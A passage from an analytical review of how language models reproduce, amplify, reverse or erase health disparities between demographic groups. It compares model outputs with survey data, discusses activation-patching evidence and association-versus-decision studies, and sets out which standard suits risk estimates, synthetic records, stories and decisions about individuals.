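The table gives the clearest comparisons with population figures. Its labels are approximate because the studies don't report every interval that the careful rule requires.

| Study and disparity | Population | Models | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keough: depression score, low minus high income | 3.29 | 4.75 | amplified |
| Keough: depression score, women minus men | 0.70 | 0.84 | close to reproduced |
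| Keough: depression score, Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.13 | undetermined (income held fixed only in the models) |
| Krieger and colleagues: men among heart attack patients | 61% | 93% | amplified |
| Krieger and colleagues: men among hypertension patients | 49% | 88% | introduced |
| *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*: women among depression and anxiety patients | 60–67% | nearly all | amplified |

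In the first three rows, the population figures are raw differences, while the simulated figures hold the other listed characteristics fixed. The last three rows are raw shares of patients. No row compares the same causal component in the model and the population, so none can confirm or contradict Plečko's direct effects.

Studies that asked a model to invent a patient with a given disease found the largest exaggerations. When rates differ modestly between groups, nearly all the invented patients can come from one group. A model that writes about men more often in general can also appear to associate heart disease specifically with men. Amplification also occurs when the prompt specifies the group, as the income gap shows, but it is much smaller.

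Racial differences are the most likely to shrink or disappear when the prompt specifies race together with other characteristics. The simulated gaps between Black and White profiles and between Hispanic and White profiles were both close to zero, and Qwen's direct effect for diabetes nearly vanished when the prompts gave real people's characteristics. But this pattern isn't general, since the simulated gap between Asian and White profiles was substantial and Gemma's direct effect for marijuana was a clear reversal.

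The studies differ in the type of group, the disease, the model and the form of the question, so they don't show that models exaggerate class and sex differences but ignore race. When GPT-4 chose the patients' race itself, it exaggerated the share of Black patients for several diseases, so models don't always ignore race when they describe illness.

A single experiment could help explain why published studies differ. A tester could take one current model and one condition, such as hypertension, and ask the model for the diagnosis given a person's race and sex, for a description of a patient with the condition, and for a description of a patient with no diagnosis named. The third set of answers would show whom the model describes by default. If the formula above then gave the same ratio of rates as the first set, the model would associate group and disease consistently, and the differences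 between studies would come mainly from how researchers asked the question.

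## Whether a departure from the survey shows social bias

Gemma's marijuana stories reverse the survey's direct effect. Plečko interprets the reversal as a "stereotyped belief" about minorities and warns that it may spread to tasks such as risk scoring. This interpretation adds three claims to what the stories show:

1. The model holds a belief about the group, beyond its habits in writing stories.
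2. The belief is a stereotype rather than a guess made without the relevant figures.
3. A model with this belief will treat people unfairly.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the next.

### What would justify the word "belief"

Stories can depart from a survey for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned about a group. Fiction has its own conventions, and a character who uses marijuana may make a better story than one who doesn't. This convention would raise the rate of marijuana use for every group, and it would create a disparity if the model followed it more often for some groups. Safety training, which discourages offensive output, could make a model less likely to describe minority characters as ill or overweight. The wording of the prompt can also change the result.

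For an audit, it is enough to say that a language model has a belief about a group if its outputs express the same claim across different kinds of task and when the wording changes, and if something identifiable inside the model causes them to. This definition leaves open whether a model can have beliefs in the human sense.

Some evidence shows that different methods of measuring bias agree. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined language models' attitudes to a style of Dutch that young people of many ethnic backgrounds speak, comparing a word-association test with direct ratings of ethnic groups. Models with stronger stereotyped associations also tended to give more stereotyped ratings. The rank correlation was 0.58 when the association test left language and ethnicity unstated, and 0.67 when it mentioned them. The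 second correlation may be higher partly because mentioning language and ethnicity makes the two tasks more alike, according to the study.

These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show that any single model gives the same answer both ways. Ratings that ranged from neutral to mildly stereotyped could correlate perfectly with much stronger associations if both measures ranked the models in the same order. The two methods may well disagree on survey questions too, since GPT-4o's stated distributions were much more accurate than its simulated answers. If Gemma stated that minorities use less marijuana but wrote stories in which they use more, it would be misleading to attribute either view to it. Plečko used one story template for each stage and no second method, so his results don't show whether Gemma's reversal meets the first two conditions.

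### Evidence from inside a model

Each layer of a language model calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and observe how the output changes. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied this technique to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*.

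The researchers began with diseases for which the model made nearly all patients women, such as multiple sclerosis (94%). They took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the name of the disease, in one middle layer. At normal strength this had no effect. At double strength or more, the model made every patient a man and changed little else in the description. Activations from the word "prostate" also worked, and they changed the gender in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries. The model therefore has a fairly general internal signal for gender. Its signal for race was more spread out, across early and middle layers, and harder to change.

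Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether these signals affect a medical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. They either inserted the activations for a gender or race or stated the gender or race in the prompt. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share of patients the model judged to be at risk.

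| | Activations inserted | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 ± 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Black minus White | 8.25 ± 5.8 | 4.3 |

The two methods agree on the direction of both differences, which is good evidence that the associations don't depend on a particular phrase. The associations may still be accurate, since women do have higher rates of depression. The study doesn't compare the 3.5-point difference with the one among real patients with anxiety. Inserting activations at double strength also creates a state that may never occur in ordinary use.

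In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B, a much smaller model than Plečko's, choose among invented university applicants whose names suggested their race. It admitted 26% more White than Black applicants. They found a set of activations that represented race and replaced each applicant's values with the average across races, which reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. But changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race, so the same correction might not work with other prompts.

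These experiments show that an association can have an identifiable cause inside a model. Nobody has published such evidence for Gemma 3 27B's marijuana stories. For now, it is safer to say that the stories Gemma writes under Plečko's prompt link minority characters with marijuana use than to say that Gemma believes minorities use more marijuana.

### Stereotype or ignorance

A model can get a racial disparity wrong simply because it is bad at health statistics. Plečko and colleagues found low scores across their benchmark, including on questions that didn't mention race or sex. To test whether training against bias was lowering the scores, they compared the 118 tasks that name sex or race with the 51 that don't. Most models did only slightly worse on the tasks that name them, and the researchers concluded that such training doesn't explain the poor results overall.

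Even the modest gap may have nothing to do with race or sex. Of the 118 tasks that name race or sex, 86 describe people by two or more characteristics, compared with 8 of the other 51, and models score lower on such tasks. The best scores for stated percentages are 41 with one characteristic and 33 with several. If naming race or sex made no difference, these scores would still average about 35 for the tasks that name them and 40 for the rest.

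A general lack of knowledge could therefore plausibly explain many errors about race. A model that had learned nothing about how diabetes varies by race would probably give similar people of different races similar rates, as Qwen roughly did when it supplied only the diagnosis. A lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for a large effect in the wrong direction, which suggests that the model has learned something misleading.

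Gemma's departure from the survey could reflect the familiar American stereotype linking Black and Hispanic people with drugs. The raw rate of marijuana use in 2023 was slightly higher for Black adults than for White adults, so a less damning explanation could be that Gemma learned this difference and wrongly extended it to Hispanic adults. Separate results for Black and Hispanic characters would help distinguish the two explanations.

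Qwen's diabetes reversal doesn't obviously follow a stereotype. People commonly associate Black and Hispanic Americans with more diabetes, but Qwen gave its minority characters the healthier profiles. Safety training that discourages unflattering portrayals could have this effect, although Plečko didn't test for it. Both models' errors are reversals, but only Gemma's would convey a familiar prejudice to a reader.

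A tester could check whether a model's errors come from stereotypes or ignorance by predicting their direction in advance. Independent raters would first record which group people commonly associate with each of 20 outcomes. The tester would then count the outcomes for which the model's disparity departs from the survey's in the direction of the stereotype. The outcomes should have little real disparity, or a disparity that contradicts the stereotype. Otherwise a model that exaggerated every real difference would appear to follow stereotypes. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more of the 20 would match the stereotype only about 2% of the time.

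It would also help to repeat the audit with a characteristic that carries few stereotypes, such as living in Ohio rather than Indiana. If the errors were as large for states as for races, ignorance would be enough to explain their size.

### Whether models from one developer share a pattern

If a developer's training data or safety methods caused the departures, models from that developer should resemble each other. Plečko measured the distance between models over all 27 effects and found that models from the same developer were no more alike than models grouped at random. The two Llama models were 0.39 apart, the two Qwen models 0.62 and the two Gemma models 1.22. The average distance within families that had more than one model was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.76 when he shuffled the family labels 5,000 times (p = 0.62).

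This is weak evidence that developers don't matter. The test has only four pairs of related models, and the Gemma pair has a large influence on the average. Plečko notes that he couldn't calculate the test's statistical power. The DeepSeek pair is also questionable, because DeepSeek-R1 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. The reported average implies a distance of about 0.97 for this pair. Without it, the average falls to 0.74, still close to the random figure.

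Sampling error increases every measured distance. If each effect had a margin of error of 2.5 points, two identical models would differ by about 1.4 points per effect, or 0.39 in total. The two Llama models are also 0.39 apart, so they could be much more alike than they appear. A better test would use larger samples and more models from each developer, and compare versions of the same model before and after safety training.

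### From associations to decisions

Plečko's study includes no decisions about people, so his warning that bias may spread to other tasks is a hypothesis. Researchers who have tested the link between associations and decisions have found conflicting results.

An early study of a language model's decisions found a pattern that negative stereotypes wouldn't predict. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or an organ transplant. They varied only the person's age, race and gender, which produced 9,450 prompts. Compared with a 60-year-old White man, Claude was more likely to favor women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and less likely to favor older people. The effects of race and gender were generally smaller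 when a name implied them than when the prompt stated them. Some instructions greatly reduced the differences, including a statement that discrimination is illegal.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, measured associations and decisions together. In one test, a model assigns either "Julia" or "Ben" to each word in a list about home and office life. If h is the share of Julia's words that are about home, and o is the share of Ben's words that are about the office, then

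$$\text{bias} = h + o - 1$$

A score of 1 means Julia gets only home words and Ben only office words, and 0 means no association. Across eight models, stereotyped associations appeared for 19 of 21 stereotypes. One of the models was GPT-4, which had shown little or no bias on standard tests.

In an experiment linking associations to decisions, GPT-4 completed the word test and then, in the same prompt, assigned two people to roles, such as leading a workshop on home or on management. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. If GPT-4 made stereotyped decisions 50% of the time at a score of 0, it would make them about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

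However, the decisions closely resembled the word test, and GPT-4's answers to that test were already in its context when it made them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance may limit how well the result applies to real decisions. GPT-4 was also less biased when it answered yes or no about one person instead of choosing between two, which may partly explain why Tamkin and colleagues found a different pattern.

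The strongest contrary evidence comes from Chile, where some surnames are associated with the elite. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight models different surnames and had them divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige and types of school for people with each surname. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared under both elite and common surnames, with the same qualifications or circumstances.

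| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

An equivalence test showed that the effect on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation for five of the models, including Gemini and Claude, which had the strongest associations.

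The correlation between the two measures across models was 0.20, but with only eight models its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The models also used the scoring scale very differently, and replacing raw scores with the standardized effects in the table changes the correlation to −0.19. The correlation is too uncertain to be useful. The results for individual models are much more informative, because they show that a model can have a strong association and still make nearly identical decisions.

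The two studies gave the models different amounts of relevant information, which could explain the conflict. Abdullah X's candidates came with four kinds of relevant evidence, while in Bai and colleagues' test GPT-4 invented the profiles itself and had little other information. An association may influence a model most when such evidence is missing.

Suppose a clinic orders a drug test whenever a model estimates a patient's chance of recent marijuana use at above 20%. If the true rate among people like the patient is 15% and the model adds 8 points because of the patient's race, its estimate of 23% will trigger a test. If the patient's record already contains a recent test result, the race-based estimate may make no difference. A tester could check this with pairs of medical notes that differ only in the patient's race, where half the pairs state whether the patient uses drugs.

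A model's medical decisions can also depend on how it is asked. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) had models schedule medical appointments, and concluded that the models relied on stereotypes linking patients' identities to their medical needs. The bias often shrank when the models had to explain their decisions.

Changing a model's association and seeing whether its decisions change is a stronger test than correlating the two. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In most settings, systems built on the retrained models classified people more fairly in credit, employment and income datasets. This supports a causal link, at least for gender, although retraining may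 also have changed other things that affect decisions. The training aimed for equal probabilities regardless of real repayment rates, so the results don't show that matching an association to a survey would make decisions fairer.

A biased recommendation can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated language models that favored some races. The participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. However, the researchers built the preferences into the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a biased association would produce such advice.

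### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have long compared people's beliefs about groups with official figures. In 1978 Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked several groups of Americans what percentage of Black Americans, and of all Americans, had characteristics such as a high school diploma or a place on the welfare rolls. They divided one answer by the other:

$$\text{diagnostic ratio} = \frac{P(\text{characteristic} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{characteristic} \mid \text{everyone})}$$

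A ratio far from 1 means the respondent sees the group as distinctive. McCauley and Stitt compared these ratios with ratios from government data. Respondents usually got the direction of the difference right but tended to understate its size, which is called dampening when a language model does it.

Lee Jussim and colleagues later reviewed many studies of this kind and argued that racial and gender stereotypes are often fairly accurate. Critics accepted some of the numbers but disputed the interpretation. Charles Stangor pointed out that a person can hold an accurate belief about a group and still make a mistake by applying it to an individual. Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian argued that many stereotypes aren't beliefs about percentages. People accept that mosquitoes carry malaria even though most mosquitoes don't, and they can accept a general claim about an ethnic group in the same way. Someone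 could estimate a group's rate of drug use correctly and still regard drug use as part of what its members are like.

Accuracy doesn't settle whether a belief is prejudiced. A landlord who knows the exact rate of unpaid rent in each ethnic group and rejects every applicant from the group with the highest rate is discriminating on the basis of an accurate belief. Someone who underestimates a group's rate of diabetes may have no prejudice against it, but the error could still harm members who miss out on tests as a result. A language model may likewise be unfair to a group even if it matches the survey, and amplifying a disparity doesn't prove hostility towards the group.

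Psychologists also disagree about whether beliefs about a group affect how its members are treated. Jussim has argued that stereotypes have little influence on how people judge someone once they have relevant information about that person, which resembles Abdullah X's result for models. Bai and colleagues note that researchers still debate how well tests of implicit bias predict human behavior.

### What the survey comparison catches

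A survey comparison can still detect problems that other tests of bias miss. A parity test, for example, checks only the size of the difference between groups. For marijuana, the direct effect in a model that reproduced the survey would be 3.8 points, while Gemma's is 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Both models would pass a parity test with a tolerance of 5 points and fail one with a tolerance of 3.

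Association tests have a similar limitation. Bai and colleagues' score is zero when a model associates both groups equally with every word, but equal associations aren't always accurate or desirable. Jessica Hullman gives the example of yoga in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on an early version of their work. She expects most people would still want a model to associate yoga more with women because more women do it. Survey data lets a tester distinguish an association that exists in the population from one that the model has exaggerated or invented. Splitting the disparity then gives a developer a starting point, as it did for Qwen.

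Hullman suggests judging a demonstration of bias partly by how likely the task is to come up in real use. By that standard, questions about a user's own health matter more than stories like Plečko's, but researchers can use the reversals in the stories to choose which health questions to test first.

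## Deciding by use whether to reproduce a disparity or remove it

A hospital forecasting its diabetes cases needs the real disparity between groups, but an employer should not apply that disparity to a job applicant. Amplification, dampening and reversal only describe how a model differs from a survey, so these labels don't distinguish between the two uses. Whether the difference does harm depends on how people use the output.

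| Use | Suitable target | Most harmful departure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a person's disease risk | Survey rates for similar people | Reversal, then erasure |
| Creating synthetic records | Survey rates for planning, parity on chosen pathways for some training data | Reversal, though all three labels matter |
| Writing stories and teaching cases | A realistic or deliberately varied mix across many cases | Amplification, and reversal towards a stereotype |
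| Deciding about individuals | Parity, except on justified pathways | Any unjustified effect, even one that matches the survey |

Mistakes also do more damage in some uses than in others. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine applications of language models by severity. It places medical decisions, mental health assessment, legal judgment and recruitment in the most severe group, education in the middle and general-purpose chatbots in the mildest. But one person may ask the same chatbot for a story and then for their risk of diabetes, so the standard has to depend on the request rather than the product.

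### Accuracy, parity and context

People who favor accuracy apply the reality standard, under which a model should match the best available measurements. But an accurate prediction of the wrong quantity can be unfair. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) describes a widely used medical tool that relied partly on past health costs to predict patients' risk. The health system had spent more on White patients on average, so the tool gave them higher risk scores.

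Parity protects individuals from being judged by their group's average, but enforcing it can suppress correct answers. When Wang and colleagues added standard instructions against bias to the prompts of three models, the models became worse at recognizing real group differences in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

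Wang and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the question. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. For each set of 2,000, they calculated two scores:

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + F}$$

Here A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of the 1,000 that call for it. F is the number on which it distinguishes between them when it should treat them alike. A model scores zero on the first measure if it never distinguishes between groups, and poorly on the second if it always does. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on these. Prompting models to take group differences into account raised the first score and lowered the second.

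*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* reports better results when a model first decides whether group membership should matter in the situation and then answers the question. This two-step method gave the highest difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But correcting the model's first decision didn't always improve its answer, so a developer can't assume that a model that identifies the right standard will act on it.

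A standard that depends on context suits health disparities best, since neither accuracy nor parity works for every use. But it gives little guidance until someone specifies which standard applies in each context. Wang and colleagues' questions don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently.

### Estimating a person's disease risk

Diabetes screening shows what is lost when a risk model leaves out race. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 US adults with two formulas. One used only age and body mass index, and the other added race and ethnicity. Their data came from NHANES, whose blood tests also detect the undiagnosed cases that screening is meant to find.

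The formula without race made systematic errors. Among Asian adults with an estimated risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White adults with an estimated risk of 2%, slightly under 1.5% did. The formula also underestimated the risk of Black and Hispanic adults. Adding family history, income, health insurance and several other characteristics didn't remove the errors.

The researchers then asked how much these errors would affect decisions. Let screening cost 1 unit, including the patient's time, and let finding a case of diabetes be worth r units. For someone with risk p, the expected gain from screening is

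$$rp - 1$$

Screening is worthwhile when p is above 1/r. Coots and colleagues set r at 70, which gives a threshold of about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% in current guidance. The table shows their results, with a screening cost of $100.

| Group | Same decision with and without race | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
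| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The gains are small because most people are well above or below the threshold with either formula. The people whose decisions change are near the threshold, where screening brings little net benefit or loss. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2025), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people would receive the same recommendation whether or not the formula included race.

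The argument changes when there isn't enough care for everyone who would benefit. If a health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the risk threshold for diabetes screening would rise to about 6%. Screening someone at that threshold has an expected gain of 70 × 0.06 − 1, or 3.2 units, so wrongly excluding them costs about $320. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then benefit minority groups roughly ten times as much as it does under ordinary screening.

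#### The case for removing race

Vyas and colleagues argue that a correlation between race and illness isn't enough reason to put race in a medical formula. Their examples include an equation for kidney function that multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21, so a result of 50 became about 60. This made the kidneys look healthier and could delay a referral or a transplant. They think that most racial differences in health data reflect the effects of racism rather than genetics. If so, adjusting for race does nothing about the cause and may lead doctors to treat the effects of injustice as unchangeable.

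They don't want doctors to ignore race, and they support recording it in health statistics. Before putting it in a formula, they would ask three questions:

1. Does strong evidence support the adjustment?
2. Is there a plausible causal explanation for the difference?
3. Would the adjustment reduce health inequities or worsen them?

Several formulas have changed since 2020. Laboratories across the United States have dropped race from kidney estimates, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician. In 2026, new US guidelines also dropped a heart-risk equation that used race in favor of one that uses kidney health, diabetes and zip code, among other factors. The AAFP, an association of family doctors, reports that a new calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean doesn't use race and is about as accurate as the old one.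 But in a study of 48 clinical calculators cited by the magazine For The Record, developers had removed race from only seven.

These changes show that other measurements can sometimes replace race without much loss of accuracy. They also weaken one of the 2025 results from Coots and colleagues, who treated the old heart-risk equation as correct when they calculated what is lost by leaving race out. Their diabetes result is harder to dismiss because they compared the estimates with actual cases, and the errors persisted after they added other characteristics.

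The kidney and diabetes cases also differ in who benefits. The kidney adjustment made Black patients seem healthier, which could deny them care. Using race in diabetes screening raises the estimated risk for minority groups, so they are offered more tests. The answer to Vyas and colleagues' third question therefore supports using race in diabetes screening. Their second question has no clear answer, because a direct effect is only the difference that the recorded characteristics don't explain.

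#### What an erased direct effect would cost

When Qwen supplied only the diagnosis, it erased the survey's direct effect for diabetes. Someone who wants race-free formulas could see this as an improvement, but it would be an error to someone who wants accurate estimates. The results for screening suggest that this error would change few decisions about Black and Hispanic adults. Asian adults could be harmed most, but Plečko's comparison leaves them out.

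This comparison assumes that the model gets the overall rate right, as a formula fitted to survey data does. A language model could erase an effect by giving everyone the lower group's risk or the higher group's. Take two invented people of the same age and weight, a White adult with a 1% risk and a minority adult with a 2% risk:

| Effect in the model | White estimate | Minority estimate | Who gets screened | Loss |
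|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 1.0% | 2.0% | minority adult | $0 |
| Dampened | 1.2% | 1.8% | minority adult | $0 |
| Amplified | 0.8% | 2.4% | minority adult | $0 |
| Erased, at the lower rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | neither | $40 |
| Erased, at the higher rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | both | $30 |
| Reversed | 2.0% | 1.0% | White adult | $70 |

Reversal does the most harm because it makes both decisions wrong. Amplification and dampening do no harm here, but they can when they push an estimate across the threshold. If the minority adult's true risk were 1.2% and the model's estimate were 1.8%, the needless test would cost $16 more than its expected benefit.

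A risk estimate should therefore match survey rates for similar people, using direct measurements instead of race wherever they work equally well. Accuracy matters even more when a person asks a chatbot for the number itself, because an answer of 1% instead of 2% misinforms them even if their doctor would order the same test either way.

### Creating synthetic patients and records

Health planners can use synthetic records to estimate demand without exposing real patients' data. For that purpose, the records should reproduce the survey's disparities. In Plečko's survey sample, Black and Hispanic adults have 320 more cases of diabetes per 10,000 people than White adults. In Qwen's fully generated stories, they have 970 fewer. A planner who relied on those stories would move diabetes services away from the group that needs them more.

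Amplification and dampening also distort such plans by exaggerating or understating one group's needs. Simulating a change requires more than matching the total gap. To predict how a weight-loss program would affect the racial gap in diabetes, a planner needs records with the right differences in weight between groups and the right link between weight and diabetes. Errors in the two could cancel out, so that the records match today's gap but still give a wrong forecast.

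The target changes if the records will train a system that makes decisions. In the job-applicant example from Okanović and colleagues, an analyst testing an employment service wants parity on some pathways only, removing the direct effect of sex on employment and salary but keeping the differences that come from education.

But removing disparities can defeat the purpose of a test. Suppose the employment service gives low scores to anyone who has worked part-time. This rule puts women at a disadvantage if they are more likely to have done so, but test records in which men and women work the same hours would hide that disadvantage. An auditor looking for discrimination should keep the real differences in hours, while a developer training a new system may want to remove their influence. Whoever publishes synthetic records should state which pathways they changed, because a later user may have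 the opposite need.

### Writing stories and teaching cases

A target rate of marijuana use makes sense only across a large number of stories. In a single story, the character should follow the writer's instructions. Few readers use fiction to estimate drug use, so little is lost if a model gives every group the same rate. Reversing a disparity is worse when the reversal follows a stereotype, as in Gemma's marijuana stories, because it can mislead readers even if they never compare rates between groups.

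Equal representation isn't always appropriate in fiction either. Wang and colleagues mention the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced, which contradicted history. They consider creative tasks too vague for their benchmark because the prompt doesn't show whether the user wants the world as it is or as it should be. One remedy is to let the user choose. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify gender, so a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". A story program could likewise offer several characters when the user hasn't specified one.

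Teaching cases need more care because students learn from the pattern across cases. At the rate Krieger and colleagues found for GPT-4o, a set of 20 heart attack cases would include about 19 men, compared with about 12 in a realistic set. Students who saw only one woman in the set might be slower to suspect a heart attack in a female patient. Amplification does the most harm in teaching because it removes the less typical patients, whom students most need to learn to recognize.

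Matching the survey exactly isn't always best. If a group makes up 5% of patients with a disease, a realistic set of 20 cases would include one person from that group. A teacher may reasonably include four or five to show how symptoms vary, as long as students also learn the real rates.

### Deciding about individuals

A person applying for a job or a loan should not receive a worse decision because other members of their group have worse outcomes. For these decisions, the direct effect should be zero, whatever the survey shows. If an employer used a model to guess which applicants use marijuana, a model that reproduced the survey's direct effect would be unfair to White applicants, and Gemma's reversed effect would be about as unfair to Black and Hispanic applicants. A model that dampened the survey's direct effect would be less unfair than one that reproduced it.

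Rozado (2026) tested directly for equal treatment in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Twenty models chose between two people in situations such as a promotion or a layoff. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped, so equal treatment would give each sex half of the choices. The models chose women for 56.4% of favorable outcomes and 48.7% of unfavorable ones. Differences between ethnic groups were extremely small. In the gender test, the models also tended to choose the person listed first, who received 57.2% of favorable outcomes.

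Deleting the gender label reduced the women's share only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because the names still revealed each person's sex. Rozado recommends hiding such clues and monitoring the results for each group. Even perfect hiding would remove only the direct effect of group membership. A model can still reject people from certain zip codes when race is hidden, so someone must decide whether each indirect effect is justified. A driver's license is relevant to a delivery job, but the applicant's neighborhood probably isn't.

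Parity also has several meanings, and they can conflict when groups have different rates. Suppose a test for a disease detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. If 10% of group A and 15% of group B have the disease, the share of flagged people who are ill is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.8}{0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.1} = 47\% \qquad \frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.1} = 59\%$$

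The test has equal error rates in the two groups, but a positive result is more likely to be correct in one group than in the other. An organization that promises parity has to specify which quantity it will equalize.

Scarce medical care is the hardest case because risk estimates help decide which people get treated. Coots and colleagues (2025) imagined that only the quarter of adults with the highest heart risk could receive statins, which lower cholesterol. Using race in the risk estimates would bring Black patients a net benefit equal to about 80 more successful treatments per 10,000 people, but it would give lower priority to some Hispanic, Asian and White patients. If race improves the estimates that much, ignoring it seriously harms health. A hospital should still look first for measurements that explain the difference, since a patient who loses a place because of race has a stronger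 complaint than one who loses it because of a test result.

### Generating text with chosen pathways removed

A user who wants to keep some pathways and remove others can't get this by asking for "unbiased" text. Okanović and colleagues built a system for the purpose, called Causally Fair Generation. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the facts that the user supplies, such as sex and age, and those the story must add, such as education and salary.
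2. The system uses survey data to estimate how the missing facts vary among people who match the supplied ones.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a collection or asks a language model to propose one, which the user can check.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which pathways to keep as justified, and the system adjusts the data to match.
5. The system draws one complete record at random from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around it. If the story gets a fact wrong, the system can ask for another.

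The adjustment in the fourth step preserves people's ranks. Suppose a woman earns more than 70% of women with the same age, education and type of employment. To remove the direct effect of sex, the system gives her the salary that exceeds 70% of salaries among comparable men. If the user removes all direct and indirect effects, both groups get the outcomes of the comparison group at each age:

$$P_{\text{adjusted}}(y \mid x, z) = P_{\text{survey}}(y \mid x_0, z)$$

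For diabetes, this means giving Black and Hispanic adults the same rates as White adults. That may suit a set of stories, but in records for health planning it would understate how common the disease is among Black and Hispanic adults.

Removing one pathway can also make the plain disparity larger or reverse it. If removing one part of the survey's diabetes gap left the others unchanged, these gaps would remain:

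| Effects removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 points |
| Direct | −2.5 points |
| Direct and indirect | −5.2 points |
| Spurious | 8.4 points |
| All three | 0 |

Without the direct effect, Black and Hispanic adults would have less diabetes than White adults, because they are younger on average. A user who checked only the raw disparity might think the system had failed.

#### Results

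The researchers first tested whether the system could reproduce the original disparities, with none removed. Four models generated every attribute of each person, including race or sex. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the total disparity for the final outcomes (marijuana use, diabetes, and salary in one real and one synthetic population).

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to reason first | Given survey probabilities | Full method |
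|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

Unaided, the two larger models were no better than Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller and older. Adding survey probabilities reduced the error of both Qwen models but tripled Llama's. This was an unfavorable test of the probabilities, though. The prompts named no race, sex or age, so the probabilities were overall rates with no information about disparities.

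In a further test on marijuana use and synthetic salaries, the prompt gave the models each person's protected attribute and background, along with the relevant probabilities. The average error was 9.20 points, about the same as with a plain prompt (9.18) and well above the full method's 1.59. As in the studies of sampling, the models had trouble producing a distribution even when given the relevant rates. The full method avoids this problem by drawing the values itself.

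When the researchers then removed a chosen effect, it shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the other seven, the effect was already below 0.8 points. Removing all three effects reduced the average disparity in the final outcomes from 6.56 to 0.54 points.

The researchers also tested a case in which they treated education as a justified pathway, so they removed every effect of sex on salary in the synthetic population except those that pass through education. The average gap fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points. It isn't clear whether 4.15 is the right amount, because the reported results don't separate the effects through education from any others that the system failed to remove. The researchers could calculate the correct figure, because they wrote the equations for this population.

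#### Limits

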